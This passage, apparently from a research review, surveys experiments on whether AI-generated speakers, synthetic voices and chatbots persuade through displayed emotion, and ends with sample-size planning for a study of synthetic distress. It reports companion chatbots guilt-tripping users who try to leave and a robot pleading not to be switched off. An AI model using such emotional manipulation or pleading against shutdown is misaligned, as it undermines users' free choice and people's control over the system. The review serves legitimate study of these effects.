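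Charities are now generating such pictures. Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) reported that researchers at the University of East Anglia had analysed 171 AI-generated images from 17 voluntary organisations and found that poverty was the dominant theme. In two studies described in *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), people were less willing to donate, and suspected more manipulation, when an appeal disclosed that AI had designed it than when it credited a human. A third study found that the drop in willingness was smaller when the charity explained that it used AI to cut overhead costs. These comparisons tested the effect of disclosure, not of sadness. If a sad face and an AI label each arouse suspicion, together they could turn a neutral effect on donations into a negative one.

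An avatar's changing facial expression increased hypothetical donations in one study. Takagi and Terada (2021), in *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking on donation*, asked people to imagine receiving 1,000 yen and to choose with a slider how much to give to children orphaned by traffic accidents. Some saw an anime character who looked sad when the slider was at zero and grew happier as the amount rose, while others saw her with a neutral face throughout. The 98 participants gave an average of 456 yen with the changing face and 313 yen with the neutral one (*d* of about 0.5). Because the changing face also responded to the participant and rewarded generosity with a smile, a character who stayed sad throughout would be a better test of displayed distress.

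### Chatbots and robots that plead

Companion chatbots sometimes plead with users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with six popular apps and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some, for example, made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app, produced no manipulative replies.

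De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a bot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies, five of them manipulative. People stayed for an average of 15.9 seconds when the bot replied with a polite goodbye, and 41.7 seconds when it replied "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" (*d* = 0.38). That emotional plea was the least effective of the five manipulative replies. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for 97.8 seconds, apparently by making them curious.

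Participants' ratings of their own guilt did not explain why they stayed. Those who stayed often hadn't given in. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they were leaving. One replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The experiment varied only text, with no face or voice, so it does not isolate the effect of displayed emotion.

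In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues gave 85 people the chance to turn off a small humanoid robot after two tasks together. For 43 of them, the robot objected with "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that everything would stay dark. Thirteen of them left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after the plea and 4.7 seconds without it.

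This is a large effect on a real action, but the comparison with silence combines the request, the stated fear and the surprise of hearing a machine object, so it does not isolate the effect of displayed emotion. Some participants who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it. Others said it had asked them to, its behaviour surprised them or they were afraid of doing something wrong. Surprise may also explain why people hesitated longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike until it begged.

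## What AI-generated speakers on video have shown

Most experiments with AI-generated speakers have compared video with text, or synthetic speakers with real ones, without varying the speaker's emotional expression. Experimenters still need these results to judge how much of a weeping avatar's persuasive advantage over a transcript would remain if the avatar were calm.

### What video adds to text

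The best baseline comes from ordinary human video. MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes two experiments with 7,609 Americans that Chloe Wittenberg and three colleagues published in 2021. One used 48 political advertisements and the other 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript or received nothing. Video made people modestly more likely than text did to believe that the events in it had really happened, but its advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

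The gap in persuasion between the video and the transcript was about as large as the gap between the transcript and nothing, which implies that the video was about twice as persuasive as the transcript. MIT News presents this as a sign of how little video adds, but the video's advantage was small mainly because the transcript itself had so little effect.

The transcripts were also unusually full and included "a comprehensive description of key visual cues" (from the paper, quoted by Hendrix, 2021, in *Researchers*). A transcript of a tearful speech would presumably have mentioned the tears. If reading about distress works nearly as well as watching it, as the research on rape complainants suggests, comparing video with transcripts would miss much of the effect of tears. The comparison also misses any advantage video has in catching attention, because the researchers chose what each participant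 saw.

AI-generated video has not reliably had even this modest advantage. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint posted in September, used survey experiments on foreign policy to compare an AI-generated video with a long text illustrated by AI-generated images, a plain long text and a short text. The researchers expected the video to provoke the strongest emotions and shift policy preferences the most, but it did neither. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the illustrated one.

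All three long versions outperformed the short text on every measure except attentiveness. An experimenter who compared the AI video only with the short text might therefore have credited the realism of the footage, even though a longer text worked just as well. The experiment did not include a real video or vary the level of emotion, so it can't show whether a human speaker, or a more distressed one, would have done better.

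Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested two false news stories on 982 Americans. One was that a missile had struck flight MH370, the airliner that vanished in 2014, and the other was that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed to a peace deal. The AI-generated material was all still images, and the videos were real footage presented in a false context, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI-generated speakers.

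Hameleers and van der Meer found that the value of video depended on the story. For MH370, format made no detectable difference to credibility. For Ukraine, the real video was more credible than the text, but its lead over the AI images was less certain. The results may differ between the stories because plausible footage of two presidents is easy to find. Format did not affect felt emotion for either story.

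Deepfakes, which are videos that give someone a synthetic face or voice, have also deceived people no more than other formats have. *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises two experiments with 5,750 Americans, in which deepfakes of public officials fooled people, but no more than similar misinformation in headlines or audio did.

### When the avatar can answer

The clearest advantage for a talking avatar comes from an experiment in *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four AI avatars about sustainable shopping, type to a chatbot about it, or do neither. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Before and after the conversation, participants chose between pairs of products on a screen.

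People who had spoken with any of the avatars chose more sustainable products than people who had used the chatbot, with no detectable difference among the four avatars. The unnamed woman also had an advantage over the chatbot, which is the fairest comparison because the two had similarly ordinary identities and access to the same facts. Attitudes were harder to change. Only the whale detectably improved them, and only compared with having no conversation.

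The avatars' advantage could have come from the face, the synthetic voice or having participants speak instead of type. Speaking for at least five minutes may make people more engaged, whatever is on the screen. The choices were also hypothetical, because no one bought or received the products.

The whale avatar came closest to a messenger in distress, since it described how changes in the Arctic affected its home and pod. Among the 287 people who returned about two months later, those assigned to the whale still chose more sustainable products than the control group did. Some had spoken with it again in the meantime, so the effect may not have come from a single conversation. The whale also had its own instructions about what to say, so even if it had done better than the other avatars, the experiment could not have separated the effect of its manner from the effect of its words.

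### Einstein and Curie on video and on paper

A fixed recording of an AI-generated speaker can do worse than text. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people got the life story of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie, either as a deepfake video of the scientist telling it or as text. The readers became more absorbed in the story, an experience psychologists call transportation. *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, another version of the same paper, calls this advantage of text a "reverse modality effect".

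The researchers also concluded that because viewers were less absorbed than readers, they found the message less credible, identified less with the scientist and had weaker intentions to share the story. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because the study randomly assigned people to watch or read, but did not randomize how absorbed they became.

Soto-Sanfiel and Fu, in *Deepfaking the Past*, also used accounts by Einstein and Curie, with 332 Americans and two sessions a week apart. Readers remembered more than people who watched the deepfakes and judged the account to be truer, both immediately and a week later. Viewers' ratings of its truth also fell faster. This is some reassurance against the worry that viewers will remember a synthetic speaker's claims but forget their doubts about the speaker.

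Text may have had the advantage for several reasons. Readers can set their own pace and reread a sentence. Viewers who know that Einstein died in 1955 can also tell that the recording is fake without examining his face. Neither experiment compared the deepfake with an actor delivering the same words, so viewers may have disliked the deepfakes rather than video in general. The experiments also didn't vary the emotion. A flat delivery may have made Einstein dull, and if so, a livelier one would have narrowed the gap.

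### An experiment that varied both emotion and appearance

*AI Can Correct but Not Convince* reports the experiment closest to the question of synthetic emotional expression. Researchers showed 996 people a TikTok-style video containing health misinformation. Most participants then saw one of sixteen videos debunking it, while a control group saw no correction. The speaker in the debunking video was a scientist or an influencer, appeared human or AI-generated, and used a neutral or an emotional style.

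The corrections reduced belief in the misinformation by about 25%, with no significant difference between human and AI-generated speakers. Participants nevertheless rated the human speakers as more credible and trustworthy, and were more willing to share their videos. Participants inclined to defer to AI did not show this preference. Emotional style had no detectable effect on belief, credibility, trustworthiness or sharing intention. It also made no detectable difference whether the speaker was a scientist or an influencer.

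The abstract gives no result for the interaction between appearance and style. The overall result for emotion doesn't show whether there was one, because an emotional style that helped the human speakers and hurt the AI-generated ones by the same amount would have made no difference on average.

The interaction would also be hard to detect. If all seventeen groups were the same size, about 470 people saw an emotional correction and about 470 saw a neutral one, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly *d* = 0.2. Testing the interaction means comparing four groups of about 235, so the effect of emotion would have to differ between human and AI-generated speakers by nearly *d* = 0.4 to be equally easy to detect. The benefit of emotion could therefore be meaningfully smaller for AI-generated speakers without the experiment showing it.

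A null result for emotional corrections is also weak evidence about whether tears persuade. An emotional style can involve different wording as well as a different delivery, and Phillips and colleagues found that emotional wording reduced belief in written claims. The speakers were also correcting someone else's mistake. If people believe speakers who show the emotion they expect, showing distress would help a scientist explaining a health myth very little, and would be more useful to a villager whose house has flooded.

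People trusted the AI-generated speakers less but learned as much from them, and research on political disinformation has found a similar pattern. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a social media post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. Some saw an authentic video. Others received the same false message through the authentic video with a misleading caption, a crudely edited version or a deepfake.

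Participants found neither the crude edit nor the deepfake very credible, but both caused a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of von der Leyen. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. A weeping avatar may therefore persuade viewers even if they give it low credibility ratings.

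### Political deepfakes and the emotions of viewers

Solomon, Madsen and Zulato (2025), in *Unmasking political deception*, tested whether deepfakes move people as much as real speeches do. They showed 261 people one-minute videos of Joe Biden and Donald Trump giving speeches. One group watched real clips from the 2024 presidential campaign. Another watched deepfakes of the two men delivering speeches that ChatGPT had written to evoke trust, empathy and inspiration. The third watched deepfakes of Biden giving Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speech and Trump giving the Gettysburg Address.

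Trust, empathy and inspiration did not differ significantly between the groups for either politician. Solomon and colleagues took this to mean that real and fake speeches provoke comparable emotional reactions, but their experiment cannot establish that. With fewer than 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.4 or more. The real and fake videos also used different words, so an unconvincing delivery of a moving speech could easily score the same as a convincing delivery of an ordinary one. If people found the fake Trump as inspiring as the real one, Abraham Lincoln's words may be part of the reason.

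The measures were also only loosely related to what viewers felt. The example question for empathy was whether the speaker understood the concerns of ordinary people, which a viewer can answer without feeling anything. The researchers described the measures as indirect.

Political affiliation explained about 25% of the variation in how authentic participants found Biden and 41% for Trump, while the type of video explained less than 2% for either. An unfamiliar speaker is therefore a better choice for an experiment on tears, because viewers have no loyalty to her that could mask the effect of the tears.

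Before the main experiment, the researchers held focus groups with 13 people. One participant suspected a deepfake because Biden's mouth did not match his words, but another attributed the mismatch to a cut between takes. A third said hearing the crowd made a speech more authentic and trustworthy. Background sound can evidently affect how viewers judge a speaker, so the neutral and emotional versions of a clip should have the same soundtrack apart from the voice.

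*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from 10 countries and found that deepfakes heightened emotions. This does not show that a synthetic face conveys emotion well, since a fake video of a politician saying something outrageous can upset people because of what he says.

### What synthetic faces and voices lose

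Face-swapping, which puts one person's face onto footage of another, appears to weaken the emotion in the original. When researchers used facial-analysis software to compare face-swapped videos of real people with the authentic versions, the swapped faces generally showed less emotion overall and less negative emotion. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* likewise found that swapping degraded the facial movements that convey emotion. A computer model detected the fakes more accurately when the expressions were emotional.

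Swapping the face of a weeping actress to make a synthetic villager may remove some of the visible distress, so an experimenter needs raters to confirm that the original and swapped videos look equally sad. Software trained on real faces may misread swapped ones, so software alone is not enough for this check.

In the comparison of swapped and authentic videos, weaker emotional responses to the deepfakes were associated with higher credibility. The researchers varied the origin of the videos but only measured emotion, so this result does not show that a calm avatar is more believable than a distressed one. Viewers may have doubted a face because they noticed something wrong with it, and become uneasy as a result.

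Visible flaws can reduce credibility even when the message has little to do with emotion. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2023 experiment in which 365 Americans watched a roughly seven-and-a-half-minute lesson about viruses. The presenter was real, or had a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. The synthetic versions lowered the message's credibility and made the presenter seem less vivid, but had little effect on learning.

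In two other experiments, Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint ghost image over the real video, which also reduced credibility. Some of the loss of credibility from a poor deepfake may therefore come from poor picture quality in general. The synthetic narration also used a new voice, so some viewers may have preferred the original presenter's voice.

The table shows what each set of researchers varied. "Origin" means whether the material was real or synthetic.

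| Research | Emotion | Modality | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, 2021 | No | Yes | No |
| *Let's Get Reel* | No | Yes | No |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | No | Yes | Only together with modality |
| *Deepfakes Fool Voters* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | No | Yes | No |
| *Resurrecting Historical Figures* | No | Yes | No |
| Soto-Sanfiel and Fu | No | Yes | No |
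| *AI Can Correct but Not Convince* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weikmann and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Solomon and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but the words changed too |
| Face-swapped and authentic videos | Measured only | No | Yes |
| Wegmann and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

### What better generators could change

A paper's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its videos. Wegmann and colleagues published in March 2026, but they made their synthetic presenter in 2023 by animating a portrait only 256 pixels wide and pasting it into the original footage. Hameleers and van der Meer collected their data in December 2023. Solomon and colleagues used newer commercial tools, ElevenLabs for voices and synclabs.so for video, but a focus group participant still noticed that the lips didn't match the speech.

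In 2026, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn made avatars with Google's Nano Banana image generator and ElevenLabs voices. They gave the avatars an animated look to avoid the discomfort that almost-human faces can cause, so their results provide little evidence about how people respond to a synthetic speaker who looks real.

Better generators should remove much of the penalty for visible flaws. Weikmann and colleagues cite two studies in which high-quality deepfakes were as credible as authentic videos. The lower trust in AI-generated speakers who debunked health myths might also disappear, if viewers were reacting to awkward faces and voices. If viewers trusted the speakers less because they knew they were artificial, better generators would help only when viewers didn't know, for example because the video had no disclosure label.

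Newer generators can also show stronger distress. In an investigation for GADMO, the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory, AFP Fact Check examined more than 70 accounts sharing AI-generated videos and images of Ukrainian soldiers. In one ten-second clip, lines of soldiers weep in muddy fields and hold their heads. AFP found technical flaws, but software that can produce this scene can also produce a weeping villager. Current tools may therefore convey stronger emotion than the weakened expressions in face-swapped videos suggest.

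More realistic tears would not necessarily be more persuasive. Andrews and colleagues used photographs of real people, and participants found the sad woman less sincere than the neutral one. A perfect synthetic imitation of her would presumably raise the same doubts. Greater realism could at most make a synthetic recording as persuasive as a human one, and in the 2021 experiments human video changed attitudes only slightly more than text did. A generated speaker could have a larger effect if it answered each viewer, as the avatars in the shopping experiment did, or if its makers tailored its face and manner to the audience.

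Researchers could measure how much the generator matters by making the same neutral and distressed clips with a 2023 tool and a current one, as long as the speaker looks equally sad in both distressed clips.

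## What emotional and synthetic voices have shown

The villager could also make her accusation in a phone call or a voice message, where her distress would have to be audible. Voices are easier to study than video because experimenters don't have to animate a face or match lips to speech. But they still need to know which features of the voice they are changing.

### How a voice conveys emotion and confidence

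Sad speech tends to be slow, quiet and low, with little variation in pitch, while frightened speech tends to be faster and higher. Every voice also has small irregularities in pitch (jitter) and loudness (shimmer), which can grow when a speaker is upset. Listeners judge confidence from some of the same features. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, cite research in which speakers seemed more competent when they spoke faster, paused less and let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence.

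*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) reports an experiment that used eight versions of each of 24 sentences, combining two levels each of pitch variation, loudness and duration. Each of the 66 listeners heard every sentence once, with three sentences in each version. If listeners were asked how distressed the speaker sounds instead of how sarcastic, the same design could show the experimenter which combination of features to use for the villager's voice.

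### Persuading by sounding confident

Van Zant and Berger tested whether people can persuade others by changing only how they speak. In their first experiment, 24 speakers read the same positive review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade someone to buy it. Each of 713 listeners heard one recording. The persuasive readings made listeners like the television slightly more (*d* = 0.15). The effect was 0.18 in a second experiment and 0.28 in a third, in which speakers recommended a task that listeners thought they might do.

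The persuasive tone worked even though listeners noticed it. In the third experiment, they were more likely to think the speaker was trying to persuade them (*d* = 0.22). In the second, some speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. This made the review less persuasive overall, but the tone helped about as much as it did without the announcement.

In the fourth experiment, 1,313 people heard a man or a woman recommend a task and then chose between that task and another. The persuasive tone raised the proportion who chose the recommended task from 76% to 81%. It also made the speakers seem more confident (*d* = 0.49) and more sincere (*d* = 0.43). By contrast, the sad face in the experiments by Andrews and colleagues reduced perceived sincerity. Van Zant and Berger used only two speakers and acknowledge that they may have picked unusually persuasive ones.

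According to the researchers, a confident tone persuades because it makes speakers seem to hold their opinion more strongly. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself because it relies on mediation analysis. It is also unclear which features of the voice produced the effect. Speakers who were trying to persuade spoke louder and varied their volume more, and listeners responded better to recordings with these features. But accounting for both features reduced the estimated effect of the persuasive tone only from 0.10 to 0.09, so volume explains little of it.

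Experimenters should be careful with volume. They often set all clips to the same average loudness, which keeps a technical difference between recordings from influencing listeners. But this also removes part of the emotional display, because quiet crying becomes as loud as ordinary speech.

### Whether distress could work the same way

A villager who speaks haltingly may sound unsure of what happened. But if confidence persuades by showing how strongly a speaker feels, distress could persuade in the same way. A woman who can barely finish her sentence may sound unsteady but clearly sincere. The kind of distress also matters because panicked shouting is loud and varied, like the persuasive readings, while muffled crying is neither.

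The television and the task were also matters of opinion. Van Zant and Berger suggest that a fast pace and few pauses may matter more when listeners need to judge accurately, as they do when deciding whether a dam operator gave a warning. Distressed speakers often slow down and pause more. A distressed, pleading voice may also strike some people as pushy, and in the fourth experiment, listeners who found the speaker pushy were less likely to choose the recommended task.

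An experimenter could separate distress from uncertainty by recording the villager's statement in four ways: calm and firm, calm and hesitant, tearful and firm, and tearful and hesitant. If tears reduce belief only by making her sound unsure, listeners should believe the tearful, firm version as much as the calm, firm one. The experimenter should also ask listeners to rate separately how certain she seems that there was no warning and how strongly she feels about it.

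Some evidence suggests that a confident tone helps synthetic voices too. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 native Chinese speakers rated statements about geography and trivia spoken in confident and doubtful tones. Eight people had recorded the statements, and software had cloned their voices. Listeners found the clones less trustworthy than the originals (*d* = 0.60). Voices that sounded more confident received better ratings, and on several social qualities the difference was greater for the clones. But the analysis used how confident each listener thought a voice sounded, not the tone the researchers had assigned, so it shows only a correlation.

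The same study found that more expressive voices had more social appeal if they were human, but not if they were cloned. It measured expressiveness with a statistical composite that mainly reflected speed and loudness, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a clone that sounds upset would gain sympathy.

### Recognising emotion in synthetic speech

Distress in a voice can serve as evidence only if listeners recognize it as distress. Fan and Liu (2025), in *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, asked 38 people at a Chinese university to identify the emotion in neutrally worded Mandarin sentences, such as one saying that a package should arrive today. Two trained speakers recorded the human versions, and the speech generator Seed-TTS produced the synthetic ones. Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025), in *Attractive synthetic voices*, played 75 Americans the sentence "Kids are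 talking by the door" in four human and four synthetic voices, each in four emotional styles.

| Emotion correctly identified | Human voices | Synthetic voices | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Liu, all five emotions | 79.8% | 72.7% | 20% |
| Fan and Liu, sadness | 81.9% | 69.9% | 20% |
| Fan and Liu, fear | 69.5% | 61.1% | 20% |
| Bruder and colleagues, all four styles | 67.0% | 51.8% | 25% |

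In both experiments, listeners recognized the emotions in synthetic voices far more often than chance, but sadness and fear, the emotions that matter most for displayed distress, were among the harder ones to recognize. If three in ten listeners don't hear the villager's sadness, an experiment will underestimate the effect of audible sadness. Strength of expression seems to have been less of a problem, since Fan and Liu found no detectable difference in how intense the human and synthetic emotions sounded.

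The synthetic voices sounded less natural, averaging about 4.0 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the human ones. Fan and Liu attribute part of this gap to missing jitter and shimmer, because clips with more of these irregularities sounded more natural. But if they pooled human and synthetic clips, any feature more common in human recordings would show the same pattern. The synthetic clips were also compressed and had a lower sampling rate than the studio recordings, which may have made them sound worse. Adding jitter to some synthetic clips and not to others would test the explanation better.

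Bruder and colleagues probably underestimate what current software can do. They generated their voices in December 2022, and one of the two services had no style called "sad" or "angry", so they used "tired" and "furious". Some listeners may not have heard sadness in a voice meant to sound tired.

In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human and cloned voices of familiar and unfamiliar speakers, and concluded that listeners' social knowledge affects how they interpret emotion in synthetic speech. Results for an invented villager may therefore not apply to a relative's cloned voice crying on the phone.

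Listeners in the experiment by Bruder and colleagues found voices less attractive, and were less willing to interact with the speaker, when they thought the voice sounded sad or angry. This was true of both human and synthetic voices. It doesn't necessarily mean that sad voices are less persuasive, since people may believe a speaker they would rather not talk to.

### What changes when listeners think the voice is AI

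For their second study, Fan and Liu told 26 people that every voice they would hear was human and 27 people that every voice was AI-generated. Both groups heard a mixture of the two. People who thought the voices were human trusted them more, whether the voice was angry (*d* = 1.37), sad (0.73) or happy (0.57). They also scored about 15 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale of whether they would follow the speaker's advice, and were more willing to donate.

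These effects are much larger than those Gallegos and colleagues found when they labelled written policy arguments. A small sample can exaggerate an effect, but the value of a colleague's advice also depends more on who gives it than the value of a policy argument does.

Sad voices received 0.40 points more empathy than angry ones, but the statistical interaction between sadness and the "human" label was −0.78. Fan and Liu describe the label as partly offsetting the benefit of sadness. But if the 0.40 refers to listeners who thought the voices were AI, as it would in a standard model of this kind, the label more than offset the benefit, and listeners who thought the voices were human gave sad ones 0.38 points less empathy than angry ones. This would be surprising if people discount synthetic sadness because no one feels it.

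The finding is weak because the study used different situations for each emotion. Sad voices announced schedule changes or gave personal advice, while angry ones criticised a project or asked for donations, so people may have been responding to the situations rather than the voices. Since no sad voice asked for money, the study cannot show whether audible sadness increases donations.

### Persuasion by synthetic voices

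Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, had 212 people interact with an agent that recommended a camera by text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice whose prosody reflected what the user already knew. The adapted voice produced a better attitude towards the brand than text did. That difference includes the effect of using voice instead of text, and the researchers' summary reports no advantage of the adapted voice over the standard one. The prosody also conveyed information, not emotion.

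OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the largest published test by an AI company, an experiment with over 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races. Participants either listened to an audio clip from the GPT-4o voice model or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and reported hypothetical party preferences. AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and AI conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the reported effects were 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, so little seems to have lasted.

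The ratios are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the size of the human effects or any margins of error. If the human clips moved opinion by only one point, the AI clips moved it about a fifth of a point less. The system card also doesn't say whether the human and AI speakers used the same words, so the difference may not come from their voices.

People OpenAI recruited to look for risks worried that misinformation might be more persuasive if the model spoke "emotively or emphatically". The published results do not compare an emotive voice with a neutral one, and no AI company appears to have published a newer voice test that does.

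*The Sound of Persuasion*, from Brigham Young University, comes closer to isolating a feature of the voice. AI agents held phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions but were randomly assigned a male- or female-sounding voice. The voice's gender made no difference to persuasion overall. With about 2,150 people per voice, the experiment could reliably detect an effect as small as roughly *d* = 0.09, so any average difference was probably very small.

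However, female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while male voices showed no such drop. This fits the idea that a speaker's persuasiveness depends on what the audience expects of them. Distress could likewise help a female voice and hurt a male one, so an experiment on synthetic distress should include both. To isolate the effect of distress, the method would have to change to fixed scripts, because agents with the same instructions can still say different things, especially if people respond differently to male and female voices.

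Newer language models can also persuade people in spoken conversation, though the best evidence comes from a very small group. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), by Moore, Goodman and colleagues, introduced the PersuasionTrace research platform. In the study's audio condition, 24 people spoke with GPT-5, which argued against their initial position on a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". Their beliefs moved further toward the model's position than those of people who had discussed an unrelated topic (*p* = 0.002).

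Participants could also read a transcript on the screen, so the words may have persuaded them without much help from the voice. A text version with 32 people also worked, but with groups this small, only a difference of about *d* = 0.8 or more between text and audio would be easy to detect. Moore and colleagues did not vary the emotion in the voice, but their platform would suit such an experiment because participants report their belief after every turn. If the villager's voice broke in the third turn, the researchers could see whether belief changed after that turn.

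*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports much larger effects. The researchers gave synthetic Mandarin voices an authoritative, urgent, friendly, emotional or uncertain manner. When 36 people chose between products, an authoritative voice raised the selection of the target product from 2.9% to 61.7%. The authoritative voice seems to have presented only the target, while a neutral voice presented the alternatives. If so, people may have chosen the target because it stood out. Giving every option the same voice, and varying that voice between participants, would avoid this problem.

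The "emotional" voice in that study expressed joy and sympathy, not distress. Zhang and colleagues report that a moderate version often worked better than an exaggerated one, which is a reason to test more than one level of distress. Experimenters should also measure the finished audio. Zhang and colleagues designed the urgent voice to be louder than normal, but its exaggerated version averaged 61.4 decibels, compared with 67.9 for the neutral voice.

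### A month with an engaging voice

Only one large randomised trial has compared text, a neutral voice and a more expressive one over several weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the four main outcomes as loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial did not measure belief or persuasion.

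People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. After accounting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence with either voice than with text (coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). These advantages shrank among heavier users.

Adjusting for time spent makes the comparison less reliable, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Someone who spends ten minutes a day with a text chatbot may be lonelier to begin with than someone who spends ten minutes with an engaging voice. The engaging voice's instructions also made both its intonation and its content more expressive, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of a warmer tone. The trial does suggest that tone might matter in another way, since an expressive voice has more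 time to persuade people if it keeps them talking for longer.

### When emotion makes a synthetic voice seem human

Emotional delivery could also persuade by hiding that the speaker is synthetic. Listeners in the experiment by Bruder and colleagues correctly identified 85.6% of the human clips but only 55.2% of the synthetic ones, and did worst with synthetic voices they thought sounded angry. The researchers suspect that people still expect artificial voices to be unemotional. Voices that seemed sad did not show the same pattern.

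In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) found similar reasoning among listeners in a study of phone scams. They wrote four scripts, such as a warning about bank fraud, and had human and synthetic speakers deliver each one calmly and urgently. The 22 listeners often said that expressive voices were human and flat ones were AI. More listeners chose "human" than "AI" for all four urgent synthetic clips, but for only two of the four calm ones. With so few clips and listeners, that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall accuracy of 37.5% is low partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer.

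Emotion could increase trust by making a voice seem human, if people trust a voice more when they think it is human. This could happen even if nobody feels sympathy or treats the distress as evidence. Telling listeners beforehand that the voice is AI would block this route, so any increase in trust that remained would need another explanation.

No published experiment appears to have compared a distressed synthetic voice with a neutral one saying the same words and then measured belief. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) describes an experiment on synthetic speech that uses pictures to alter the listener's mood but does not vary the emotion in the voice. Researchers could make the missing comparison with few changes to the design that Bhatti and colleagues used. They could replace the urgent delivery with a distressed one, use many more voices and listeners, and ask how likely the caller's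 claim is to be true before asking whether the voice is AI.

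## Choosing the sample, the number of clips and the analysis

Suppose an actress plays a mother who falsely claims that hay fever tablets left her son permanently deaf. She delivers the claim either neutrally or in distress, and participants see either the original footage or a synthetic speaker generated from the same performance. Each participant watches one clip and then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that the tablets can cause deafness.

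The researchers have to guess the size of the effect to decide how many participants to recruit, because no published experiment has estimated it for synthetic distress. The sample sizes below are based on an assumed change in belief of 0.15 standard deviations, or 3.75 points if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. This matches the effect of a persuasive tone in Van Zant and Berger's first experiment and is smaller than the usual effect of distress in rape complainants. If the true effect is smaller than assumed, all of these sample sizes are too low.

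### How many people

Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and they test at the 5% significance level. An estimate passes that test when it is more than 1.96 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to be about 2.80 standard errors. When researchers compare two groups of *n* people, the standard error is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so:

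*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

With *d* = 0.15, that comes to about 700 people per group, or 1,400 in all.

Testing whether tears raise belief more for a human speaker than for a synthetic one takes many more people. The interaction is the difference between two differences, so it contains the chance errors of four averages, and the required sample doubles to 31.4/*d*² per group. If tears raise belief by 0.15 for human speakers and have no effect for synthetic ones, the interaction is 0.15, and detecting it takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all. If synthetic tears work half as well as human ones, the interaction is only 0.075 and the study needs about 22,000 people. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so if it is also half the size, the sample has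 to be 4², or 16, times as large.

The required sample size therefore depends as much on the shape of the interaction as on the size of the main effect, so *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions by shape before recommending sample sizes. If synthetic tears reduced persuasion by 0.15 and human tears increased it by 0.15, the interaction would be 0.30, and 1,400 people in total would be enough.

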